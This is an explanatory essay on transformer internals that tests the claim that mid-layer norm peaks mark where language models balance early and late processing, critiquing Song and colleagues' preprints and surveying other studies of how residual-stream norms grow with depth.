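# Whether norm peaks in middle layers mark where transformers balance early and late processing

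## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Most large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are transformers, neural networks that stack several dozen copies of one unit, which researchers call a layer or a block. Text enters the stack as lists of numbers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, and after the last layer the model turns them into a prediction of the next word. Anyone with access to a model's files can record the numbers at every layer, and one of the simplest ways to analyze them is to measure how large they are and how their size changes with depth.

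In the November 2024 preprint *Layer Importance and Hallucination Analysis in Large Language Models*, Song, Huang and colleagues suggested that a peak in this size around the middle layers marks layers that balance the flow of information between the early and late parts of the network. Testing this balancing claim requires specifying which numbers the size refers to and what a layer would have to do to balance that flow.

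### From a token to a prediction

The claim concerns decoder-only transformers, the GPT-like design in which each position in a text can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each one in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, and the number of entries in it is the model's width. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) lists Meta's Llama 3 8B with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the older GPT-2 XL with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

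Each token has a running vector that starts as its embedding, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no computing itself and all layers communicate through it.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call a feed-forward network). Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds the result to the token's own stream. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second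 matrix to get back to the model's width, and adds the result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives both parts in matrix form.

What the two parts add, taken together, is the layer's update. Write h(l) for the residual stream on its way into layer l, and u(l) for that layer's update. Then

h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l)

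*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the same equation for each part separately and notes that it also works backwards: the update is the difference between two successive states, h(l+1) − h(l). So a record of the stream before and after every layer contains all the updates as well. Running the equation through all L layers gives

h(L) = h(0) + u(0) + u(1) + … + u(L−1)

where h(0) is the embedding. Every update enters this sum with the same weight, and nothing in it forces layer 30 to get layer 2's contribution by way of layer 16. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream, as Elhage and colleagues point out, unless another layer actively deletes it, which a layer can do by adding the negative. It is tempting to think of an assembly line, where station 30 gets only what station 29 has made of everything before. That picture misleads for transformers, and it misleads in a way that matters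 for a claim about go-betweens.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the model draws the next token.

Some recent models do not use a plain sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team that replaces the equal weights with learned weights over the outputs of earlier layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model that uses a version of this design. The equations above do not hold as written for such models, and "the residual stream at layer 16" has to be redefined before anyone can measure its size.

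### Where the model rescales

Transformers rescale vectors at fixed points in the network to keep training stable. Layer normalisation, the classic method, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

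Where the model normalizes matters more here than how. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three placements. In the table, x is the residual stream and Part is the attention or MLP part.

| Design | Result of one part | Effect on the residual stream | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(x + Part(x)) | The model rescales the stream after every addition | The original transformer, BERT |
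| Pre-norm | x + Part(Norm(x)) | The stream keeps its own size up to the final normalisation | Llama 3 |
| Peri-norm | x + Norm(Part(Norm(x))) | The stream keeps its own size, but each addition arrives rescaled | Gemma 2, OLMo 2 |

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls pre-norm prevalent and notes that other placements have replaced post-norm in modern models. In a pre-norm model, each part receives a rescaled copy of the stream, but the stream itself is not rescaled until the end. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes this additional normalisation, which the model applies right before it predicts.

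In a pre-norm model, the MLP receives a normalized copy of the stream, so recording the stream and recording the MLP's input give different sizes from the same run. In a post-norm model, the update equation applies Norm to its whole right-hand side, so the stream's size can accumulate little from layer to layer. Curves from BERT, which is post-norm, and Llama 3, which is pre-norm, therefore show different quantities even if they carry the same label.

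### Two norms and a variance

A norm is a single number for the size of a vector. Take a vector with four entries, (4, −2, 2, 1).

Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values: 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9.

Its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = √25 = 5. This is ordinary length, the distance from the origin to the point with those coordinates.

Its variance is the average squared distance of the entries from their mean. The mean is 5/4 = 1.25, and the variance is about 4.69.

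The vector (5, 0, 0, 0) also has an L2 norm of 5, a mean of 1.25 and a variance of about 4.69, but its L1 norm is 5, while the first vector's is 9. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when the length is spread over many entries and smaller when it is concentrated in a few. At the opposite extreme, (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) still has an L2 norm of 5, but its L1 norm is 10.

The L1 norm lies between the L2 norm and √d times the L2 norm, where d is the width. Vectors with the same L2 norm can therefore differ in L1 norm by up to a factor of 2 if they have four entries, and by up to a factor of 64 if they have 4,096, as in Llama 3 8B. So the L1 norm can peak in the middle layers either because the vectors there are longer or because their length is spread more evenly across their entries. The L1 curve alone can't distinguish these cases, but an L2 curve from the same run helps, since it would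 peak only if the vectors got longer.

Variance needs more care than the norms because authors compute it over different sets of numbers. In layer normalisation, as Xiong and colleagues define it, the variance is taken over the entries of one vector, as in the example above. This variance equals the squared L2 norm divided by d, minus the square of the mean, so when the mean is near zero, plotting it amounts to plotting the squared L2 norm on another scale. Gupta and colleagues tested how close the mean is to zero in seven models by measuring the angle between each model's vectors and the direction in which all entries are equal. A right angle means that the mean is zero. The average angle was within about 1.5 degrees of a right angle in six of the models. In the seventh, GPT-2 XL, it was about 101 degrees, which means that the mean accounts for about 4 per cent of the squared length. For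 these models, then, a variance over entries gives almost no information beyond the L2 norm.

Song and colleagues instead define variance over inputs: they take a layer's activation (its numerical value during a run) for each of N inputs and average the squared deviations from the mean. This variance can behave quite differently from any norm. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is always 100, whatever the text. It adds 100 to the L1 norm every time but nothing to the variance over inputs, because it never varies. So the phrase "activation variance rises with depth" has at least two possible meanings, and is ambiguous unless a study says which one it intends.

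### What "the norm of a layer" can refer to

"The norm of a layer" can mean the norm of the residual stream at that depth, of the layer's update, or of the layer's weights. A norm profile plots one of these against layer number, and a model's three profiles can have different shapes.

The residual stream is a running sum. Its norm at layer 16 reflects the embedding and the 16 updates before it, and the layer just below may account for only a small part of it. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, plot the stream's L2 norm.

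The update is the layer's own contribution, and its norm can be large while the norm of the stream stands still. Let the stream be (5, 0, 0, 0) and the update (−5, 0, 0, 5). The new stream is (0, 0, 0, 5). The layer has thrown out everything in the stream and put something else in its place, with an update of length 7.1, and the stream's norm was 5 before and is 5 after. The rule behind this comes from squaring the update equation:

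‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² + 2 h·u

The double bars stand for the L2 norm, and h·u is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is positive when the two vectors point roughly the same way and negative when they point against each other. The stream gets shorter only if h·u is negative enough to outweigh ‖u‖².

A peak in the middle therefore means different things for the two quantities. If the stream's norm peaks in the middle, the later layers, on balance, cancel part of what the earlier ones wrote, since the stream's length cannot fall in any other way. If the updates peak in the middle, the stream may well keep growing to the end. For example, if a stream of length 1 receives updates of length 1, 3 and 1, all in the stream's direction, the updates peak at the second layer, but the stream's length grows from 1 to 2 to 5 to 6.

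The weights are the numbers in the layer's matrices, which are set during training and stay the same for every text. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the L2 norm of its entries, taken as one long vector. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Neither norm determines the size of the update on a given text, because a matrix that greatly stretches vectors in some directions may shrink the input it receives.

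A norm profile of the weights needs no data. The residual stream and the updates to it have a separate norm for each token in each text, so profiling them requires choosing the texts, the tokens to include, and a way to average the norms.

### The argument as four premises

With the terms in place, the balancing claim turns into an argument whose steps one can check separately. By early processing it must mean something like working out what the incoming tokens are, and by late processing something like settling on the token to come. The argument then needs four premises:

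1. The norm peaks in the middle layers.
2. A large norm at a layer shows that the layer does much.
3. Early and late processing meet in the middle.
4. The network needs its middle layers for that meeting.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. A model's norm might rise steadily to the last layer even if the middle layers do all the joining. The norm might also peak in the middle because of a few coordinates that hardly change from one text to the next, in which case the peak would not measure how much work those layers do. Pre-norm models give a further reason to doubt that it does, since their attention and MLP parts receive only the rescaled copy. Early and late processing might meet at layer 28 of 32, with the middle layers doing a lot of essential work that only prepares for it. Finally, the state halfway through the model might hold plenty of information about both the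 input token and the next one, yet the model might perform as well without the middle layers, because the residual stream carries the early contributions past them.

If the norm does not peak, or if a large norm is a poor measure of the work done, the claim loses its evidence but could still be true, and other measurements might support it. If early and late processing do not come together in the middle layers, or if the network can combine them without those layers, the claim is false no matter how high the norm peaks. Recording activations is enough to find out whether a norm peaks, but testing whether the network needs a layer requires removing the layer or changing what it adds, then measuring how much worse the predictions get.

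## The study that proposed the claim

Song and colleagues studied a score that ranks layers by importance. They removed layers from trained models, but not to test the balancing claim, which is one sentence in an appendix, in a description of a figure.

Zichen Song, Sitan Huang, Yuxin Wu and Zhongfeng Kang of Lanzhou University in China wrote two preprints about the score. The first, *AVSS* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2024), was posted on 4 November 2024. It introduces the score and tests it by pruning layers, but includes no norm profile or claim about middle layers. The second makes the balancing claim. It also reprints the pruning results, adds a version of the score for hallucinations (fluent answers that are false) and ends with a long appendix.

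### The norm profiles

The figure has nine panels. Each row covers one model on one dataset, and the columns plot activation variance, L1 norm and L2 norm against layer number. The datasets are The Pile, a large collection of mixed text; HackerNews, a component of The Pile containing technology forum discussions; and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Song and colleagues describe the curves as follows.

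| Model and data | Activation variance | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3B, The Pile | Rises gradually in the deeper layers | Peaks around the middle layers | Spikes in certain middle and deeper layers |
| LLaMa-3B, HackerNews | Rises gradually in the deeper layers | Similar, but more even, with fairly high values throughout | High mainly in the middle and final layers |
| DistilBERT, SQuAD | Concentrated in the deeper layers, and smaller than for LLaMa-3B | Rises steadily | Rises steadily to the last layer |

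Song and colleagues write, in discussing the L1 peak on The Pile, that the middle layers "might play a crucial role in balancing information flow between early and late layers". They do not define balancing or information flow, or mention the idea in the abstract or the conclusion, so it would be unfair to treat this passing conjecture as the paper's finding.

Little evidence supports the claim, even as a conjecture. Only one of the six norm panels has a clear peak in the middle. The HackerNews curve for the same model is flatter, but if the peak marked a job that the middle layers always do, we would expect it to be about as clear on forum discussions as on mixed text. DistilBERT has no such peak, although it is a six-layer compressed version of BERT and shares its post-norm design, so its curves may not be comparable with those of a Llama model.

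The L2 norm spikes in both middle and deeper layers, so the L1 peak may partly reflect how evenly the activations are spread, not just how large they are.

Song and colleagues interpret the L1 peak as a sign of balancing, the L2 spikes as possible "key transformation points", and DistilBERT's steady rise as a gradual accumulation of information. Each reading is possible, but they never describe a curve that would count against any of them, so almost any norm profile could be explained in this way.

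### What the authors leave unstated

The biggest gap is that it is unclear which quantity was measured. The appendix refers to the norm of "activations in each layer", which could mean the residual stream, the update, or something inside the attention or MLP part. A middle peak would mean something different for each.

A second figure, which covers only DistilBERT, adds to the doubt by plotting the L2 norm and the Frobenius norm as separate curves. On The Pile, the L2 norm climbs to a peak in the final layers, while the Frobenius norm stays nearly flat, with a slight peak in the middle and later layers. The two norms are equal when computed over the entries of the same activation matrix, so Song and colleagues must have computed them on different quantities or averaged them differently, and they do not say which.

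They also do not state which tokens they measured or how they averaged over them. The first token matters most because in many models its residual stream has a far larger norm than any other token's, so including it can change the shape of the curve. They do not report error bars or the number of texts they used.

The model name "LLaMa-3B" appears only in this appendix, with no version or layer count. It could be Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, or the independent OpenLLaMA 3B, which has 26. Song and colleagues do not include it in any of their pruning experiments, so they present no intervention on any layer of the one model with the reported peak.

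### The score

The Activation Variance-Sparsity Score rests on the idea that a layer matters if its activations differ a lot from input to input and few of them are close to zero. For each layer,

score = variance / sparsity

where the variance is the one over inputs, and the sparsity is the share of activations whose absolute value falls below a small threshold ε.

If four inputs give a layer activations of 4, 1, −4 and −1, the mean is 0 and the variance is (16 + 1 + 16 + 1)/4 = 8.5. If ε is 2, half the activations count as close to zero, and the score is 8.5/0.5 = 17. If ε is 0.5, none do, and the formula divides by zero. The result can therefore depend on the threshold, but neither preprint gives its value. Song and colleagues define sparsity differently in the appendix to the second preprint, as the share of activations that are exactly zero. Llama models use a smooth function in their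 MLPs, so activations there are hardly ever exactly zero.

The formula also takes one number per input, but a layer produces thousands of numbers for every token. Song and colleagues do not explain how they reduce these to one.

They reward variance on the grounds that high-variance layers tend to perform more complex transformations. They don't test this, and variance also rises when activations merely get larger. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* suggests the opposite, since its abstract links the growth of variance with depth to later layers that contribute less. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the balancing claim, because variance in LLaMa-3B rises towards the deeper layers, so this half of the score rates the late layers as important rather than the middle ones.

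The preprints are unclear about how the score selects layers for removal. Song and colleagues define a cumulative score, which adds up the normalized scores from the first layer to the current one, and they propose layers with a low cumulative score as candidates for pruning. But no score is negative, so the running total can't fall with depth, and the rule would always pick the first layers of the network. The second preprint's appendix gives a more sensible procedure:

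1. Remove the layer with the lowest score of its own.
2. Measure the model's performance again.
3. Put the layer back if performance has dropped by more than a set amount.

If they pruned this way, the performance that remains is partly due to the second and third steps. Even a poor score would look fairly good if a performance check ruled out the worst choices based on it.

### The pruning results

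Song and colleagues pruned five models: DistilBERT, StableLM-3B, and three that they label LLama-1B, LLama-7B and LLama-8B. They tested sentiment classification on about 1,200 samples from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They tested next-token prediction on about 1,500 samples from HackerNews and 800 from The Pile, and question answering on about 100 questions from SQuAD. Their main result is that models keep over 90 per cent of their performance after losing the lowest-scoring quarter of their layers.

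The results only partly support this. On SST-2, the pruned models keep 94 to 97 per cent of their accuracy, but all three rival methods also keep over 90 per cent, so the choice of layers makes little difference there. On SQuAD, the pruned models keep about 95 per cent of their F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, but only 12.5 to 15.6 per cent of the layers were removed, rather than a quarter. Next-token prediction is measured by perplexity, which has no natural "per cent retained". Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Pruning by the score raised it by between 2 and 17 per cent.

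The score ranks first among the four methods in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and third in the other three. Song and colleagues single out one of those third-place results as a success, a perplexity of 7.461 for LLama-7B on HackerNews. Two of the rival methods reach 6.891 and 7.048 on the same test, and the unpruned model has 6.374.

Nine out of twelve is a decent record, but it is hard to tell which methods the score outperformed. The papers cited for the rival methods describe a comparison of feature-importance measures for classification models, a method for explaining image classifiers pixel by pixel, and a technique for summarizing news updates. None of these ranks the layers of a language model, so someone would have to adapt each of them. The image method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes a model's output backwards through the network as "relevance". The version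 in Song and colleagues' appendix aims to conserve total relevance, so every layer has about the same total. That total cannot rank layers, and they do not describe what they ranked by instead. They also do not compare the results with removing layers at random, which would show how much any ranking adds.

Sampling error is also a problem. With about 100 questions, an average F1 near 0.5 can have a standard error of up to 0.05, and the score's lead over the best rival on SQuAD is between 0.02 and 0.03. The error on the lead may be smaller, since all methods were tested on the same questions. Song and colleagues repeated each experiment at least five times but report one figure per entry and no measure of spread.

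Song and colleagues give the least space to their most informative comparison. They also tested the layers one at a time, ranked them by importance and picked six for deletion. These differed noticeably from the layers selected using their score. They write that the score-based selection performed better, but they give no numbers. It would not be unusual for a quick-to-compute score to disagree with a direct test. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found that another popular score is a poor proxy for the loss from removing a layer.

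The pruning results are nearly irrelevant to the balancing claim. The pruning method ranks layers by variance and sparsity, not by a norm, and the tables do not list which layers were removed, so a reader cannot tell whether the middle layers were kept.

### Accuracy layer by layer

The second preprint has one other set of results that might bear on the middle layers. For their work on hallucination, Song and colleagues used a 24-layer GPT-2 model and reported four metrics for each layer on four sets of questions. The first metric is accuracy on the half of the answers the model is most confident in. The second is coverage, the largest share of answers the model can give, starting with the most confident, while keeping its accuracy above a set level. The other two, expected calibration error and the Brier score, measure how far the model's confidence differs from its actual accuracy, so lower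 is better.

Song and colleagues conclude that layers 8 to 16 generally have higher accuracy and coverage, and that the first and final layers often do worse. Here are some of their accuracies on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Layer | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| 9 | 0.327 | 0.778 |
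| 12 | 0.206 | 0.479 |
| 16 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.164 | 0.376 |
| 24 | 0.328 | 0.782 |

Accuracy reaches an early peak at layer 9, collapses by layer 16 and is highest at layer 24. On Natural Questions, layers 8 to 16 average 0.191 and layers 17 to 24 average 0.187, which is practically the same. The final layers are among the best, and the low point lies inside the range the authors call better. The two calibration measures don't support their interpretation either, because they rise and fall with accuracy and so are worst where accuracy is highest.

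It is also unclear how Song and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single layer. They may have read answers off the layer's state, or removed the layer and tested the rest. On Natural Questions and SciQ, all four values for layer 24 equal those of the unmodified model, which fits the first method. On TriviaQA, the accuracies also match, but the Brier score is 0.404 for layer 24 and 0.221 for the unmodified model.

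The numbers have a stranger property. For layer l, the accuracies on Natural Questions follow the formula

0.021 + 0.307 · sin²(3π(l − 1)/46)

to within about 0.001 at all 24 layers. With 0.761 in place of 0.307, the same formula gives the accuracies on SciQ just as closely. Real accuracies scatter. On 500 answers, for example, an accuracy of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.02, some twenty times the largest deviation from this curve. The values for layer 1 are odd too: all four metrics equal 0.021 on all four datasets, although they measure different things. Song and colleagues mention no smoothing or fitted curve that would account for either pattern.

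The accuracies Song and colleagues report for GPT-2 also raise questions, because they are about five times those reported earlier for a larger version. *LitCab* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023), a paper on making models' confidence more reliable, used the same datasets and metrics. It reports that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, had an accuracy of 0.062 on Natural Questions and 0.100 on TriviaQA. Song and colleagues report 0.328 and 0.521 for a GPT-2 with half as many layers, before any improvement. Different prompts or grading might explain some of the gap, but Song and colleagues describe neither.

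Song and colleagues' figures are much closer to those that Liu and colleagues obtained with Llama 2 7B, a far larger model. Both papers report results for the unmodified model and three standard methods of estimating confidence, on five datasets with four metrics each, which makes 80 pairs of values. In 76 of the pairs, Song and colleagues' value is 0.015 to 0.045 higher, even on metrics where higher is worse. Separate experiments on such different models would not normally differ by such a consistent amount, and the preprint does not explain why these do.

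Some of the problems are plain errors. For one of the three methods, self-consistency, Song and colleagues report an average calibration error of 0.301 over the five datasets, but the five values range from 0.092 to 0.205. They also give two formulas for the hallucination version of the score. The one in the main text adds to the variance and to the sparsity the amount by which each differs between false and correct answers. The one in the appendix is

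variance × (1 − sparsity) / hallucination propensity

and the appendix defines hallucination propensity as variance / (1 − sparsity). Put the second expression into the first and the variance cancels, leaving (1 − sparsity)². A score named after variance then doesn't depend on it. The two versions even point in opposite directions: the authors take a high value as a sign of a hallucination-prone layer in the main text and of a stable one in the appendix.

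The layer-by-layer accuracies cannot count as evidence about the middle of the network, and their problems are a reason not to take the L1 peak on trust. These problems don't prove that the norm profiles are wrong, since the profiles come from a different model and a different measurement. Neither preprint names a journal or conference or links to code, and anyone repeating the measurement would have to guess the model, the quantity, the tokens and the averaging method.

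## How norm and variance change from layer to layer

Song and colleagues found the middle peak in one model on one dataset, and it is unclear what they measured. Other researchers have recorded norms layer by layer in many models, usually for the residual stream. The L2 norm mostly rises from early to late layers for ordinary tokens, which are nearly all tokens except the first in a text. We would expect this rise from how vectors add, and we can use the same arithmetic to work out what the later layers would have to do to produce a peak.

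### What makes the stream longer or shorter

After an update, the stream's squared norm is ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖², as shown earlier. Only the middle term can shorten the stream, and it depends on direction, which cosine similarity measures:

c = h·u / (‖h‖ ‖u‖)

The cosine is 1 if the update points the same way as the stream, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.016. An unrelated update therefore leaves the middle term close to zero, and the stream gets longer.

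If a residual stream has norm 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular update of length 3, the squared norm rises from 100 to 109 and the norm rises to 10.44. If the next layer then adds an update of length 2 that points directly against the stream, the norm drops to 8.44. The norm peaks between the two layers because the second layer removes some of what was already in the stream. If the second update had also been perpendicular to the stream, the norm would have risen to 10.63.

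How strongly does an update have to oppose the stream? Write r for the relative update size, ‖u‖/‖h‖. Dividing the new squared norm by ‖h‖² gives

(‖h + u‖ / ‖h‖)² = 1 + 2rc + r²

The norm falls only if c is below −r/2. For an update a fifth as long as the stream, this means a cosine below −0.1, or an angle of more than about 96 degrees. This opposition is slight, and a visible peak takes more. For the norm to drop by a third over ten layers with updates of this relative size, the cosine has to be about −0.3 at every layer. Unrelated updates will not do this by chance, because their cosines are positive about as often as negative. A mid-depth peak in the stream's L2 norm would therefore be evidence that the later layers systematically erase some of what is already in the stream.

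The norm of the updates can peak while the norm of the residual stream keeps growing, even if every update is perpendicular to the stream.

Trained models do erase some of what is in the residual stream, but not necessarily in the layers where a mid-depth norm peak would require it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the cosine between each layer's update and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school mathematics problems. The cosine is near zero in the first layer and mostly positive for a while, then tends to be negative through the rest of the first half, which indicates erasing. Around the middle it abruptly turns positive, and the later layers mostly strengthen what the stream already contains. A peak in the middle would need the opposite order, with growth before erasing.

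In the same model, the stream's norm grows rapidly with depth, despite all the erasing in the first half. This is possible because a negative cosine shortens the stream only if it is below −r/2. With r = 0.3 and c = −0.1, the layer adds more than it erases, and the squared norm changes by a factor of 1 − 0.06 + 0.09 = 1.03.

In other models the updates are closer to perpendicular. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on making language models run faster, reports cosines close to zero for Meta's OPT models. It also reports that the stream is much longer than what any part adds to it, except in the first layer. If r is 0.1, a perpendicular update lengthens the stream by just 0.5 per cent.

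Perpendicular updates are a useful baseline, but updates in real models can't generally be treated as independent of one another. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) computed a score from how the similarity between layers' states declines with the distance between them. For a network of L layers whose updates are all perpendicular, the score would be 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of the sixteen models they tested scored lower, with the two OLMo-2 models about 40 per cent lower, and they attribute most of the gap to correlated updates. The score measures similarity rather than length, so it doesn't show whether the correlations make the stream's norm grow faster.

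### Steady growth in GPT-2 XL

In an early systematic study of norms across depth, two researchers ran dozens of short texts through GPT-2 XL in 2023 and recorded the residual stream's L2 norm at every token and layer. They found that the norm grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer, which compounds to a factor of about 8.3 over all 48 layers. Growth was steadiest between layers 5 and 41, where this rate compounds to a factor of nearly 5.

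They left the first position out of their averages because its norm shoots up early and later falls, unlike that of other tokens.

Most of the models the two researchers compared, not just GPT-2 XL, had long straight stretches on a logarithmic scale, which means the norm grew by a constant percentage per layer. In the smallest GPT-2 models, it grew even faster than that. In a few models from EleutherAI, the research group that makes the GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the norm fell in later layers. This surprised the researchers, and it is a counterexample to the idea that the norm always grows. But readers of their plots located the fall in the last couple of layers, so it does not support a peak in the middle.

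### Measurements in newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 also covers Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. The studies plot different quantities, and most measured norms for some other purpose.

| Study | Models | Quantity | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | L2 norm of the stream | Grows rapidly |
| Dhor and Chen (2026) | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B-Base | Norm of the stream | Grows by factors of 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4 |
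| Shemiranifar (2025) | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | Mean L2 norm of the stream | Generally rises, most slowly in the middle |
| Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) | LLaMA-7B, GPT-2, OPT | Standard deviation over entries | Rises steeply, then at a steady rate |

*Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports the norm's overall growth across the layers analyzed and its growth per layer, which is 11.1 per cent for GPT-2 small, 7.7 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and 32.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base. The per-layer rates cannot hold over the full depth. Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers, and growth of 32.6 per cent in every one would multiply the norm by more than 25,000, so the rate must be much lower in most of the network. A norm that rises to six times its initial value and then falls back to 4.4 times has the same overall growth factor as one that rises to 4.4 times without falling. The reported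 figures therefore confirm that the norm ends up larger than it started but don't exclude a peak in between.

Full curves are better evidence, and Shemiranifar has them. In *Void in Language Models*, he recorded norms in instruction-tuned versions of three models while they answered questions from three benchmarks. The mean L2 norm generally rises through all three. He also plotted the change in norm at each layer,

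δ = ‖output‖ − ‖input‖

and found that it tends to be smallest in the middle layers, roughly layers 5 to 15. The part of the network where the balancing claim puts a peak is thus where the norm changes least. A flat stretch followed by further growth is not a peak.

δ can be zero even when the update is large, so this doesn't show that the middle layers add little. The averages may also represent ordinary tokens poorly. In all three models, the norm is higher while the model processes the prompt than while it generates its answer. One likely reason is that the prompt contains the first token, which has an unusually large norm.

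Peng and colleagues avoid this problem in *HAAN* by showing curves for individual, randomly chosen tokens. The paper is about building faster hardware for normalization, which requires repeatedly computing the standard deviation, σ, of a vector's entries. They recorded 1/σ at the 64 points where LLaMA-7B normalizes, two in each layer. It drops sharply in the first layers. After that, its logarithm falls along a nearly straight line until close to the output, where it fluctuates more. The spread of the entries therefore rises with depth, at a nearly constant percentage rate in the later layers. They report the same pattern for GPT-2 and OPT.

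The trend is regular enough for them to exploit. Instead of computing 1/σ at every layer, their method computes it at layer i and predicts it at a later layer k from

log(1/σₖ) = log(1/σᵢ) + e(k − i)

where e is a slope they fit once on sample texts. They report a negligible loss of accuracy from skipping the computation over a suitable range of layers. A straight line could not replace the real values so easily if σ peaked in the middle of that range.

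This variance is taken over the entries of one vector and is nearly the squared L2 norm divided by the width. Song and colleagues report a rise in a different variance, taken over inputs, in LLaMa-3B's deeper layers. Growth of the residual stream can raise that variance too, since tripling every activation multiplies its variance by nine. The rise they report is therefore what we'd expect from a growing stream.

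Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, also report exponential growth across several models. Their numerical example is weak evidence because it includes a norm at layer 31 of Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers, so either the model or the layer number is wrong.

### The largest single values

In the broadest survey, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest absolute value of any single activation at each layer, rather than norm or variance. They ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 27 models and model versions from eight families. Their main comparison covers 24 of these, including Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and in 22 of the 24 the overall maximum occurs in the residual stream.

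They found no common depth for the peak. The largest value can occur in shallow, middle or deep layers, even within one family. They describe two broad patterns:

- **Jump and plateau.** The maximum rises sharply in the early or middle layers and then stays high over many layers. Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS follow this pattern.
- **Gradual accumulation.** The maximum grows more smoothly and often reaches its highest value in later layers, as in Qwen3.5 and Gemma.

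Chen and colleagues say that these descriptions come from inspecting the curves by eye. The maxima are fairly stable. When they repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 texts in four models, the standard deviation was at most about 10 per cent of the mean. The maximum varies far more between models, from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B.

The maximum could therefore peak in the middle layers, and a jump followed by a plateau could look like such a peak if the maximum fell again near the output. But the largest value among millions of tokens is a poor guide to typical values. In the layer that Chen and colleagues chose to represent Qwen2.5-7B, the maximum is 13,248, while only about 1% of activations exceed 3.94.

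The maximum entry affects the L1 and L2 norms very differently, even within its own token. That token's median entry has an absolute value of 5. The model's width is 3,584, so if every other entry had an absolute value of about 5, together they would add about 18,000 to the L1 norm, more than the maximum entry does. Their combined L2 norm would be only about 300, so the maximum entry would account for nearly all of the token's L2 norm. A few extreme coordinates can therefore determine the shape of an L2 curve while the L1 curve mostly reflects the rest of the vector, which is another reason the two curves in a figure may disagree.

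### Why the norm grows

The norm grows partly because each layer adds a vector to the stream. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, work through the simplest case. If every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the dot products between different vectors average zero, so the stream's expected squared norm after L layers is the sum of the squared lengths, L. Its norm is therefore about √L, which is 2 after four layers, 4 after sixteen and 6.9 after forty-eight.

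A pre-norm model starts training close to this case. Csordás and colleagues point out that every attention and MLP block initially produces output of the same expected size, since each receives a rescaled input. But this kind of growth slows with depth, as the fourth unit vector lengthens the stream by 15 per cent and the forty-eighth by only 1 per cent. Such growth cannot produce the nearly straight lines that researchers found on logarithmic plots of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-7B.

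For the norm to grow by a constant percentage per layer, the updates have to grow in proportion to the stream. If r, the ratio of update length to stream length, stays the same, a perpendicular update multiplies the norm by √(1 + r²) at each layer, and an update that points along the stream multiplies it by 1 + r. Liu, Zhou and colleagues assume updates along the stream but use the perpendicular formula, which gives much slower growth. To produce the 4.5 per cent growth per layer measured in GPT-2 XL, perpendicular updates would have to be 30 per cent as long as the stream, and aligned ones only 4.5 per cent. Perpendicular addition fell well short of the growth measured in GPT-2 XL, so the model's updates must point partly along the stream.

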